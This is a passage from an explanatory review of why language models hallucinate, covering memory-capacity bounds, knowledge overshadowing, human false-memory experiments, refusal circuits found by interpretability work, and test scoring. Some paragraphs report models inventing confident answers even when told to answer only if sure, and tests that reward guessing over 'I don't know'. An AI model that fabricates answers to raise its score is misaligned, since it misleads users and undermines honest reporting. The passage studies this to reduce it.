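This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that unseen statements are all equally likely to be true. A model that has learned to add routinely produces true statements that were not in its training data. Das and Srivastava also trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews and found that the innovation rate closely tracked the hallucination rate. But they counted a new sentence as a hallucination only if it could not pass as a review, so the experiment is weak evidence about facts.

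Miao and Kearns (2025, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*) provide better evidence because they changed the supposed causes directly. They trained simple models, which choose each item based on the one before it, on statements about films. As the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50 per cent. This is compatible with the theorem because miscalibration also rose. Four larger models from the T5 and GPT-2 families, fine-tuned on invented biographies, also hallucinated more when more of the biographies appeared only once.

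Miao and Kearns then deliberately worsened calibration by repeating some training examples. In the smallest T5 model, repeating 5 per cent of them ten times near the end of training reduced hallucination by about 40 per cent. In the two GPT-2 models, repetition near the end increased hallucination, while repetition at the start reduced it by 8 to 10 per cent. Poor calibration is therefore not enough by itself to reduce hallucination, as one would expect from the work of Das and Srivastava. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may produce the repeated facts too often, so some of the improvement may come from less varied output.

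Xu and colleagues (2024), among others, use the theory of computation to argue that hallucination is inevitable. They treat a language model as a computable function, and no computable function can always answer certain questions correctly. The argument applies to models of any size with any amount of data, but it does not show how often errors occur or that they affect ordinary questions. It also does not rule out a model that avoids hallucination by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a database of questions and answers combined with a calculator. If it says "I don't know" to everything else, it never hallucinates, but it can do little of what a language model does. They argue that hallucination persists after later training partly because tests reward guessing.

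### Too little memory for the facts

Even with limited data, a model could in principle avoid false statements by rejecting everything it had not seen, but it would need enough memory to record exactly what it had seen. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, isolate the effect of limited memory by assuming a closed world, in which the training data contain every fact and all other statements count as false.

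The model in their analysis has to say how confident it is that a given statement is on its list of n facts. Let μ_K be the distribution of its confidence scores for facts and μ_N the distribution for falsehoods. When facts are a tiny share of all possible statements, the memory required is about

n × KL(μ_K‖μ_N) bits

The KL divergence is the average of log₂ (μ_K(score)/μ_N(score)) over the scores that facts receive. It is zero if facts and falsehoods have the same distribution of scores, and grows as the two distributions become easier to tell apart. If the model accepts every fact and one falsehood in eight, the divergence is log₂ (1/0.125) = 3, so the model needs 3 bits per fact.

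We can see where the 3 bits go by imagining a very long list of random rules, each of which accepts one in eight of all possible statements. The probability that a particular rule accepts all n facts is (1/8)ⁿ, so we would have to search about 8ⁿ rules to find one that does. Writing down that rule's position in the list takes log₂ 8ⁿ = 3n bits. This fills the memory, and the rule still accepts one falsehood in eight. Guo and Li prove that no method does better in the limit of very rare facts.

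More generally, if a model accepts all its facts and has r bits for each, the share of falsehoods it accepts is at least

2^(−r)

One bit of memory per fact leaves 50 per cent of false statements indistinguishable from true ones, 3 bits leave 12.5 per cent and 10 bits leave about 0.1 per cent. The number that remain can still be enormous, because there are so many possible false statements. As a rough example, 3 bits about a birthday narrow 365 possible dates to about 46, and nothing in memory distinguishes the right one from the other 45.

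### Why a confidence threshold does not remove the errors

Guo and Li show that when a model has too little memory and is trained with the standard logarithmic loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, the best solution gives every fact the same high confidence. It gives most falsehoods a confidence of zero, but it gives the remaining fraction, 2^(−r), exactly the same confidence as the facts. This solution has a lower loss than being moderately confident about everything, or forgetting some facts and being sure of the others.

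With 3 bits per fact and equal weight on facts and falsehoods in the loss, that shared confidence is 1/(1 + 0.125), or 89 per cent. This is well calibrated for a test in which half the statements are true. But if only one statement in a hundred were true, just 7.5 per cent of the statements given that confidence would be true.

In the optimal solution, making the model answer only when its confidence is above some threshold does not help, because some falsehoods have the same confidence score as the facts. Any threshold low enough to accept the facts also accepts those falsehoods, and any higher threshold rejects all the facts.

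A model could use its memory differently and reject some facts in order to accept fewer falsehoods. If it accepts a share a of the facts and a share b of the falsehoods, the memory it needs per fact is

a log₂ (a/b) + (1 − a) log₂ ((1 − a)/(1 − b))

The table shows the smallest possible b when this equals 3 bits.

| Facts wrongly rejected | Falsehoods wrongly accepted |
|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 7.0% |
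| 25% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 0.4% |

Rejecting more facts therefore reduces false acceptances, but in this idealised setting, getting b down to zero would take unlimited memory as long as the model accepts any facts at all. This limit applies to any method that decides yes or no using only what the model has stored, even if it involves several rounds of checking. Looking facts up in an outside source avoids the limit.

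### Tests on small and large networks

Guo and Li tested the theory on small transformers with 8,767, 15,145 and 33,085 weights. The facts were 15,145 random strings of 15 letters, and the networks learned to tell them from other random strings. The networks gave most of the false strings low scores, but scored some as high as the facts. The theory gives the minimum number of bits per fact that a network would need to keep its errors at this level. The KL divergence between the scores of facts and falsehoods was about 12 per cent above that minimum.

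In one run of a related experiment, the minimum memory was 1.61 bits per fact. An ideal model with that much memory would give about a third of the false strings the same confidence as the facts. Giving facts more weight during training made the networks recognise them more reliably, but also made them accept many more false strings.

Guo and Li also varied how rare the facts were. When facts made up 0.3 or 3 per cent of the possible strings, the networks were 12 to 20 per cent above the minimum. At 30 per cent, they were 40 to 45 per cent above it. The theory was therefore less accurate when facts were common, a case it was not designed for.

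To see whether a pretrained model behaves the same way, they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, which has about two billion weights, on either 10,000 random 13-digit numbers or 10,000 real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. The false ISBNs had realistic opening digits and a correct check digit. Across twelve runs, the model was 14 to 22 per cent above the minimum. Pretraining helped it learn faster but did not noticeably improve its efficiency, even for the ISBNs. This is unsurprising because the false ISBNs followed much the same patterns as the real ones.

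A network close to the minimum uses the information in its scores efficiently. Using the theory to predict a model's error rate from its size would also require knowing how many bits the model devotes to the facts. The networks were trained explicitly to judge true and false strings, whereas ordinary language models mostly learn by predicting text. The falsehoods that come up when those models are used are also not a random sample of all possible falsehoods.

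The closed-world assumption makes the argument about memory clearer because it rules out missing data as an explanation. But it also counts every unseen statement as false, even if it is true, so a share of 12.5 per cent in the theory does not mean that a chatbot will be wrong 12.5 per cent of the time.

### Bits per weight

Guo and Li found that the small transformers in their experiment stored about 2 bits per weight, which they note is consistent with earlier measurements by Allen-Zhu and Li on random data. At that rate, a model with a billion weights could store 2 billion bits. A birthday takes log₂ 365 ≈ 8.5 bits, so the model could store about 235 million birthdays, not counting the information needed to identify the people.

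The Qwen model, fine-tuned with LoRA, stored far less per trained weight. LoRA trains only a small set of added weights, called an adapter, whose rank sets its size. The adapter stored about 0.27 bits per trained weight at rank 2 and about 0.17 at rank 4. The number of weights is therefore a poor measure of how much a network will store.

A model with billions of weights can run short of memory for facts, although even a million invented facts should have filled only a tiny part of the model that Kaplan and colleagues trained. Guo and Li argue that the memory available for any particular set of facts is much smaller than the total. Grammar and other regularities, which networks tend to learn first, take up part of the total. Penalties on large weights, which can erase isolated facts, further reduce the memory available.

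Pan and colleagues trained models on 400,000 invented profiles. For people who appeared only four times in training, a model with about 253 million weights was right about 40 per cent of the time, and one with 7.2 million weights was wrong about almost all of them. Both wrote fluent but false profiles instead of saying nothing. However, at 2 bits per weight, the larger model could have stored more than 1,200 bits for each profile, probably much more than a short profile needs. Its errors therefore seem to come more from too few chances to learn than from a full memory. In practice, the limit may often be how much of a network's memory training uses, rather than how much the network has.

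### Unseen facts and coarsely stored facts

The two causes can operate together. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, combine them in a model with N possible questions, each of which has one of K possible answers chosen at random. The learner sees the answers to M of the questions and can store B bits about them. It must then answer every question. Its error rate is at least

(M/N) × d(B/M) + (1 − M/N) × (1 − 1/K)

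The second part is the error on questions it has never seen, where it can only guess. The first part is the error on questions it has seen. The function d(r) gives the lowest possible error rate with r bits per fact, and is the smallest value of D for which

log₂ K − h(D) − D log₂ (K − 1) ≤ r

where h(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂ (1 − D). If there are enough bits to store each answer exactly, d is zero.

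With ten possible answers, storing one exactly takes log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, so 160 bits can hold about 48 answers. This assumes that the list of questions uses none of the 160 bits and the learner has to store only the answers. If it sees 96 facts, it has 1.67 bits for each. Solving the equation gives D = 0.26, so the learner will get at least 26 per cent of the facts it has seen wrong.

Storing 48 answers exactly and guessing the other 48 would give an error rate of 45 per cent. It is better to encode the answers together. The learner searches a collection of 2¹⁶⁰ complete answer sheets for the 96 questions, finds the one that agrees best with the true answers, and stores only its number. With a well-chosen collection, and ideally many more than 96 questions, the best sheet is right about 74 per cent of the time, but it does not mark which answers are wrong. A learner that is allowed to abstain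 might do better to store 48 answers exactly and say "I don't know" to the other questions.

If the 96 facts are half of all the possible questions, the total error rate is at least 0.5 × 26 + 0.5 × 90, or 58 per cent. Coarse storage accounts for 13 percentage points and missing data for 45. Seeing more facts reduces the error from missing data but leaves less memory for each fact. Wang and colleagues calculate this trade-off for 5,000 possible questions and a memory of 160 bits.

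| Facts seen | Error on seen facts | Error on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.1% | 89.1% |
| 500 | 65.3% | 87.5% |
| 2,000 | 78.7% | 85.5% |
| 5,000 | 83.1% | 83.1% |

More data improves the overall score here but makes each fact the learner has seen less reliable. A test of overall accuracy would not show this decline.

### Adapter size as a stand-in for memory

Wang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real models by fine-tuning them on random pairs of names and digits from 0 to 9. They could not set the number of bits directly, so they varied the number of facts and the rank of the adapter. Error on names the models had never seen stayed near 90 per cent, as expected with ten equally likely answers. The table gives the error on facts that Qwen3-8B had seen. The figure in brackets is the number of facts the model would need to know perfectly to have the same error if it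 guessed the rest.

| Facts in training | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 11.8% (1,780) | 4.7% (1,940) | 3.0% (1,980) |
| 8,192 | 70.4% (1,780) | 38.2% (4,720) | 10.5% (7,240) |
| 28,672 | 88.4% (510) | 86.2% (1,210) | 71.2% (5,990) |

Larger adapters could learn more facts, as the theory predicts, but a fixed capacity does not fully explain the results. At rank 4, the model learned the equivalent of about 1,780 facts when trained on either 2,048 or 8,192, but only about 510 when trained on 28,672. If capacity were the only limit, training on more facts should not have reduced the number learned. The new facts may have interfered with one another, or the training settings may have been poorly suited to so many facts.

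We also can't determine from the error rates whether the model stored all the facts coarsely or stored some exactly and lost the others. The theory's optimal method would store them all coarsely, but the steady figure of 1,780 fits exact storage of some facts at least as well. The difference matters in practice because a model that has lost a fact completely may be able to detect this and abstain.

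Sometimes a model has stored the answer but fails to retrieve it. After training on 512 facts, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B got 3.5 per cent of direct questions wrong but 15.2 per cent of reworded ones. A lack of memory for the answers cannot explain the extra errors.

### Facts that are only partly random

All of these theories assume that facts are random, so knowing one doesn't help predict another. Real facts are usually less independent. For example, Kalai and Vempala mention people who eat the same lunch every day. A model could correctly guess their next lunch without having read about it.

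Wang and colleagues tested a simple structure in which each independent fact determined the answers to ten questions. With 8,192 questions, the error rate was 9.1 per cent, compared with 44.7 per cent when every answer was independent. The structured version contained only about 820 separate facts, and its error rate was close to the 8.3 per cent that the model reached with 2,048 independent facts. Structure therefore greatly reduced the memory needed, but not in proportion to the number of facts. With 28,672 questions based on 2,868 facts, the error rate was 56.3 per cent, higher than for 8,192 independent facts.

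Structure also changes which mistakes a model is likely to make. In these experiments the ten digits were equally common, so when a model had lost an answer, no digit was a better guess than any other. If 60 per cent of the answers had been 7, guessing 7 every time would have cut the error rate on lost facts from 90 to 40 per cent, and nearly all the false answers would have been 7.

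## How common patterns replace rare details in recall

People also tend to fill gaps in memory with what is common, often without noticing that they are guessing. In experiments published in 1932, the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people in Cambridge read "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American story about a young man who joins a war party, realises that his companions are ghosts, and dies the next morning. They wrote the story down from memory about 15 minutes later, and again after days, months or years.

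When Frederic Bartlett asked people to retell a Native American story from memory, their versions became shorter and more conventional. Canoes became boats, seal hunting became fishing, and many people left out the ghosts or explained them away. Bartlett concluded that people rebuild a memory from a few details and their general knowledge. He mostly gave examples instead of statistics, so these experiments don't show how common each kind of change is.

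Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott measured one such distortion in 1995, with a method that James Deese had introduced in 1959. Every word on a list is associated with one word that is missing from it, called the lure. A list might contain "bed", "rest", "awake", "tired" and "dream", but not "sleep". In their second experiment, 30 students heard 16 lists of 15 words and, after eight of the lists, wrote down the words they remembered. They recalled 62 per cent of the words on those lists and 55 per cent of the lures.

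The students then took a recognition test. For lists followed by arithmetic, they accepted 65 per cent of the real words and 72 per cent of the lures. For lists they had tried to recall, they accepted 81 per cent of the lures and said they remembered hearing most of them. They accepted only 16 per cent of the lures for lists they had not heard. These errors pass the content test because the experimenters knew in advance which false word people would remember.

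### Why distortion can be the best use of a noisy memory

A memory system that shifts details towards what is typical can be more accurate than one that reports exactly what it has stored. Suppose that the stored value, or trace, is the true value plus some random noise. If both the noise and the true values follow bell curves, the estimate with the smallest average squared error is

remembered value = w × trace + (1 − w) × typical value

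where the weight w is

w = variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of noise)

The noisier the trace, the more the estimate relies on what is typical. For example, someone trying to remember when a building went up might have a memory trace of 1850, while the typical date for such buildings is 1900. If the trace's weight, w, is 0.6, the best estimate is 0.6 × 1850 + 0.4 × 1900 = 1870.

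A weight of 0.6 is right if the standard deviation is 50 years for the true dates and about 41 years for the noise. The table gives the typical error (the root mean square) for three ways of answering.

| Method | Building from 1900 | Building from 1800 | All buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the trace | 41 years | 41 years | 41 years |
| Weighted average | 24 years | 47 years | 32 years |
| Always say 1900 | 0 years | 100 years | 50 years |

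The weighted average is the most accurate overall, but it makes memory worse for the rare buildings that are more than about 80 years from the typical date. People's errors fit this model in simple tasks. Huttenlocher, Hedges and Vevea reported in 2000 that people who reproduced the length of a line or the shade of a grey square from memory erred towards the average of those they had seen.

Names can't be averaged, but a similar calculation applies. Suppose a noisy trace favours "Smyth" over "Smith" by three to one, and Smith is ten times as common. The odds are ten to three in favour of Smith, so "Smith" is the better guess and will be right 77 per cent of the time. Someone who always guesses this way will get nearly every Smyth with such a trace wrong.

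*Optimal forgetting* (Nagy, Török and Orbán, 2020) describes the same idea as compression. A memory system that has learned what the world is usually like can store a few bits about an event and fill in the rest from general knowledge. The fewer bits it stores, the more typical its reconstruction becomes. This also helps explain why chess experts remember positions from real games much better than novices do, but lose most of that advantage when the pieces are placed at random. Their knowledge of real games helps them compress only positions that resemble those games.

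*A generative model of memory construction and consolidation* (Spens and Burgess, 2024) models memory with two networks. The first quickly stores each experience, as the hippocampus is thought to do. It then replays the experiences to train the second, which represents the neocortex and learns to reconstruct them. Once the second network can predict most of an experience, the first needs to keep only the surprising parts. When the second network recalled handwritten digits on its own, its versions looked more typical than the originals. Such simulations show that this design would produce human-like distortions, but not that the brain uses it.

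An even simpler account uses only similarity. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Ray Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) took 24 published word lists and used an existing language model to represent each word as a vector. Their system "recognised" a word if its cosine similarity to the studied words reached 0.82, the threshold at which it accepted no unrelated words. It accepted 58 per cent of the lures, which Ray Barman and colleagues compare with 55 per cent in people.

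That match is weaker than it looks, because the human figure of 55 per cent comes from free recall. On the recognition test, which is closer to what the system did, people accepted 72 to 81 per cent of the lures and also some unrelated words. The system's rate also depends on its threshold. The similarity between "sleep" and the listed words is to be expected, since psychologists chose those words for their association with sleep. Still, the result shows that a memory based only on similarity between words would make this kind of mistake.

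### False-memory tests on language models

Language models are much less prone to this error when the list is in their prompt. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4.1 on 120 words from eight of the 1995 lists. It recognised every word it had seen, but it also accepted 11.4 per cent of the lures, about twice the rate for other unseen words (5.3 per cent). Two smaller models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, rejected every lure. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) tested Gemma, Llama and Qwen models on twelve lists and found that the larger ones were not susceptible.

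The likely reason is that these models keep a separate record of every token in the prompt and can look back at it through attention. People have no such record of what they have heard. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues tested this explanation in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026). They used hybrid models, which have both attention and a recurrent state, a fixed-size summary that the model updates with each token. After a model had read a list, the researchers deleted either the attention record or the summary and asked the model whether a particular word had been on the list.

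With both kinds of memory, the four main models never accepted a lure. The table compares their results with only the summary to the students' results for lists followed by arithmetic.

| | Accepted lures | Accepted unrelated words | Accepted words on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 87% | 10% | 98% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89% | 1% | 93% |
| Falcon-H1-3B | 45% | 0% | 72% |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 99% | 18% | 99% |
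| Students in 1995 | 72% | 16% | 65% |

The summary therefore preserved what the list was about, but not its exact words. In a separate test, the models could not look up a single value in a short dictionary using the summary alone. They also combined parts of different words, as people sometimes do. After a list containing "sunflower" and "moonlight", a model might accept "sunlight". Qwen3.5-4B accepted 32 per cent of such combinations, compared with 18 per cent when only the first part had appeared and 5 per cent when only the second had.

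Deleting half of a model's memory puts it in a state that never occurred in training, which could itself cause errors. In three of the four models, however, the damage was largely specific to lures. The exception was Falcon-H1-7B, which accepted more than half of the lures and more than half of the unrelated words when it had only the attention record.

A model can confuse items even when it has an exact record of them. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani gave GPT-4.1 a long list of invented objects and their locations, then asked it about real pairs and new combinations of the same items. When each item appeared in one pair, the model accepted 17 per cent of the new combinations as real. When each appeared in twenty, it accepted 53 per cent, although it still recognised at least 97 per cent of the real pairs. People also make more mistakes about items with many associations.

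### Knowledge overshadowing

A model can look back at a list in its prompt, but it has to recall facts from training using only its weights. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied how common facts replace rare ones in this second kind of recall. In their main example, a model asked for a famous singer in North Korea names Kim Jong Un, the country's leader, because "North Korea" has outweighed "singer" in producing the answer.

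They define overshadowing for two groups of training statements that share most of their wording but have different answers. If m statements have the common answer and n have the rare one, the relative popularity is

P = m / n

The relative length compares the whole question with the part that distinguishes it:

L = (shared tokens + distinctive tokens) / distinctive tokens

In "A famous singer in North Korea is", "singer" is one token and the other words make up six more, so L = 7. The hallucination rate R is the probability that the model gives the common answer to the rare question, divided by the probability that it gives that answer where the answer is correct.

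To control P and L exactly, the researchers trained models from scratch on strings of random tokens. They varied P from 2 to 100 and L from 1 to 100, and used models with between 160 million and 13 billion weights. The rate followed

R(P) = α log(P / P_c)

where α and P_c are constants fitted to the data. Each time P is multiplied by the same number, R rises by the same amount. For example, if P_c were 1 and the rate were 20 per cent at P = 5, it would be 40 per cent at P = 25 and 60 per cent at P = 125. Formulas of the same form described the effects of L and of model size. The law can hold only over a limited range, because a straight line would eventually pass 100 per cent.

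Zhang and colleagues then used the formulas to predict error rates in models fine-tuned on ordinary English sentences. On average, the predictions were off by 8 per cent of the actual rate. This is a good result for predicting both where errors occur and what they are, since the theory gives the error rate and the wrong answer. But some of the tasks were very simple. In one example with P = 5, five unrelated event descriptions all had the answer "Dubai" and a sixth had "Istanbul". A model that always answers "Dubai" has learned which answer is most common but little about the events.

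The update rule helps explain the effect because questions that share most of their tokens tend to have similar representations. If there are a hundred common examples for each rare one, the common examples together have a much stronger influence at first.

Overshadowing can also affect information in the prompt itself. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o about a dead cat placed in Schrödinger's box, it correctly answered that the cat had no chance of being alive. With a longer description of the box, it put the chance at 50 per cent, as in the original thought experiment, where the cat starts out alive.

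Their proposed remedy, CoDA, changes how a model chooses its next token and requires no further training. It removes tokens from the question one at a time and checks how much the model's predictions change. If removing "singer" makes little difference, the model is probably neglecting that word. CoDA then scores each plausible answer by

log p(answer | full question) − log p(answer | question without the neglected word)

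Suppose that a model assigns Kim Jong Un a probability of 50 per cent and a real singer 10 per cent given the full question, but 60 and 1 per cent when the word "singer" is removed. Including the word lowers Kim's probability slightly and raises the singer's tenfold, so CoDA chooses the singer.

On questions about when invented events happened, CoDA raised the accuracy of a Llama 2 model from 41.4 to 65.0 per cent. It also raised the score from 8.5 to 26.8 per cent on a test in which a passage contradicts what the model has learned, but that test measures whether a model follows the passage, not whether it can recall a rare fact. CoDA amplifies the probability a rare answer already has, so it can't help when that probability is almost zero.

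### Whether larger models overshadow more

Zhang and colleagues found that R rises with model size. They suggest that larger models compress more efficiently and so are more likely to merge a rare case with a common one. Larger models can have a higher R even though they know more, partly because R counts only one kind of mistake. A small model that does not know the rare fact still has a low R if its wrong answers are random.

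*Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tracked the rate of overshadowing throughout training, using similar random strings and models with between 70 million and 2.8 billion weights. The rate often rose to nearly 100 per cent early in training and eventually fell to zero. It rose and fell sooner in larger models, so whether they look better or worse than smaller ones depends on when in training they are measured.

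Huang and colleagues' explanation fits the update rule. At first, most of the loss comes from the common examples, so training mainly improves those. Once the model has learned them, their errors are small, so the rare examples account for most of the remaining loss and training begins to correct them. With a fixed amount of training data, a higher P shortened the period of overshadowing because the data contained fewer rare items to learn. The logarithmic law may therefore describe a stage of training rather than a permanent property of the model.

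These experiments repeated the same data many times, which gave the models a chance to recover. A rare fact may appear only a few times among the trillions of tokens used to train a commercial model. Huang and colleagues suggest that training often ends before the model has corrected its errors on such facts, but they did not test this on a commercial model.

### Lost details and unreachable ones

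A model that gives a common answer instead of a rare one may have failed to retrieve the rare one, or may never have stored it, as we would expect for some facts given the bounds on storage. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate these cases using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could usually supply it after reading the original passage up to where the fact appeared, either by continuing the text or by answering a question. They counted it as known only if the model could usually answer four questions about it without the passage. Two questions asked about the fact in its original direction, such as where the band Oasis played its first show, and two asked in reverse, such as which band played its first show at a particular club.

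GPT-5 and Gemini 3, which were leading models in late 2025, had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but without reasoning first, they failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that were not encoded fell from 85 per cent in the smallest model, with 1 billion weights, to 23 per cent in the largest, with 27 billion. But the share that were encoded and could not be recalled without reasoning grew, to as much as 40 per cent. Larger models may thus encode more facts and also have more encoded facts that they fail to recall.

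Rare facts were especially hard to retrieve. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5 per cent of the facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5 per cent from the least visited fifth. It could recall 84.6 per cent of the encoded popular facts but only 63.3 per cent of the encoded rare ones. Overshadowing would be expected among these rare facts, but the figures do not prove that a more common fact replaced each one the model failed to recall.

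The definitions exaggerate the gap between encoding and knowledge. A model had to pass only one of two tests to count as having encoded a fact, but all four to count as knowing it. If it had an independent 80 per cent chance of passing each test, it would appear to have encoded 96 per cent of the facts but to know only 41 per cent. Tests of the same fact are not independent, so the real distortion is smaller. The original passage, typically about 100 words long, may also help a model to guess.

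Another result does not depend on those definitions. GPT-5 could answer 82.9 per cent of questions in the original direction and 74 per cent in reverse. When Calderon and colleagues gave the models several answers to choose from, reverse questions were no harder for most of them. The models could evidently link the two items in both directions, but they were worse at producing the answer than at recognising it.

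Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, found further evidence in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. For each of about 1,700 questions, they sampled 1,000 answers and ranked them in two ways: by the model's output probabilities, and by a simple classifier they had trained to judge correctness from the model's internal representations. They then measured how often each method ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one. The classifier did better by 40 per cent on average, with gaps ranging from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma.

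In 9 per cent of the questions, the model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts, but the classifier ranked it first once the researchers had added it to the candidates. Some of the classifier's skill may have come from its training on about 2,000 other questions with known answers, but it could hardly have picked out the right author or record label so often if the model had stored nothing about the answer.

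Reasoning before answering lets models recall some of these facts. In the study by Calderon and colleagues, it recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that models trained to reason had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with at most 20 per cent of those they had not encoded. This benefit is surprising because the questions required no chain of deductions.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, identified two reasons why reasoning helps recall. The first is extra computation. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Accuracy on one set of questions rose from 20.6 per cent without reasoning to 26.2 per cent, although the added text contained no relevant information.

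The second reason is that related facts act as reminders. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, the model gave a wrong name. When it reasoned, it listed the kings in order and answered correctly. The researchers then removed the statement that identified the tenth king, turned reasoning off, and gave the model the rest of the list. It still answered correctly. When they gave it meaningless text of the same length instead, it named the seventh king. Across both sets of questions in the study, recalled facts helped more than meaningless text.

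A model can also recall false facts while reasoning. On the same set of questions, 41.4 per cent of answers were correct when every fact in the reasoning was true, and 26.4 per cent when at least one was false. Hard questions could cause both false facts and wrong answers, but a gap remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question. They did not insert false facts, so a poor start to an attempt may have caused both.

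By default, models also don't reason in the way that best helps recall. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that reinforcement learning can train them to retrieve more of what they have stored. Better retrieval could reduce the number of rare facts replaced by common ones, but it would not restore a detail that the weights never held.

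## What a model can tell about its own knowledge and reasoning

When a model lacks a fact or cannot retrieve it, the best reply is usually "I don't know". Models often invent an answer instead, even when the user asks them not to. Kalai and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

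Companies train chatbots to decline questions they can't answer, but this works only for some questions. Researchers have found part of the reason inside the models.

### How a familiar name switches off refusal

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question. They trained a second network to represent the activity of the model's neurons as features people can interpret. They then calculated how strongly each active feature influenced the others and the next token.

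One of the researchers' questions was which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model has no information about anyone of that name, and it apologised and said so. But when they removed the chat format and had it continue the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball".

In the chat format, features related to sport push the model towards naming a sport, while a group of "can't answer" features pushes it towards an apology. The "can't answer" features are active by default, because features that respond to almost any user question activate them. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them further. The model therefore declines unless something overcomes the "can't answer" features.

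When the model is asked about Michael Jordan, features that represent familiar people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball". The researchers tested this account by strengthening or weakening features while the model ran.

| Question | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Strengthen "known answer" features | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
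| Michael Jordan's sport | Weaken "known answer" features | Sometimes gives a word that suggests uncertainty |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Strengthen "unfamiliar name" features | Does not decline |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Weaken "known answer" features | Declines |

The last row concerns a hallucination without any interference. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", one of the most famous papers in his field, but not one he wrote. When the researchers asked about Josh Batson, a less famous scientist, the model said it could not name a paper with confidence. Karpathy's name had activated some of the same "known answer" features as Jordan's, though more weakly. The name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, although the model could not supply a correct title.

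Familiarity with a person is a reasonable guide to knowledge, because a model usually learns more about people who appear often in its training data. But it doesn't show that the model has learned the particular fact in question. If this account is right, models should be especially prone to invent answers when asked for obscure details about well-known people. The content of the error is also partly predictable, because once the model has started to answer, the most plausible title for a deep learning researcher is a famous deep learning paper.

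The causal evidence in these examples is good, but they are few and come from one model. The result in the third row of the table contradicted the researchers' expectations. They also had to change the features far beyond their normal levels to get interesting effects, and concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando and colleagues had earlier described a similar mechanism in Google's Gemma models. They identified directions in the model's representations that separate people and things it can recall facts about from those it can't. Pushing the representation along one direction made the model refuse questions about familiar subjects, while pushing it along the other made the model invent details about unfamiliar ones. They found these directions in a version of the model without chat training, but the same directions controlled refusals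 in the chat version. Chat training therefore seems to have made use of an existing representation of familiarity.

That sense does not indicate whether the stored fact is true. *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tested similar features in several languages. In Arabic, the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and steering the familiarity features still affected how it used this false belief. Even a perfect test of whether a model has something stored about a subject would miss such errors.

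### Why guessing pays

Training determines how readily a model uses this circuit to decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues' theorem about missing facts concerns the first stage of training, on ordinary text. They argue separately that hallucination survives the later stages because most tests reward it.

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is right with probability p scores p points on average if it answers and none if it declines, so answering is better whenever p is above zero. Even a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average.

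Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions. The first declines to answer the other 40 and scores 60. The second guesses on those 40, gets 10 right, and scores 70. The second looks better on a leaderboard that counts only correct answers, although it has made 30 false statements and the first has made none.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used tests and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but it may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. They argue that adding a few special tests for hallucination will not help much while the main tests reward guessing. Giving the model a search engine does not remove the incentive to guess either, because guessing can still raise the score when the search finds nothing.

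They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and charging it

t / (1 − t)

points for a wrong answer. The expected score from answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The table gives this expected score for several levels of confidence. Declining always scores zero.

| Probability of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
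|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

With a penalty of 1, the guessing model in the example drops from 70 points to 40, and the cautious one stays at 60.

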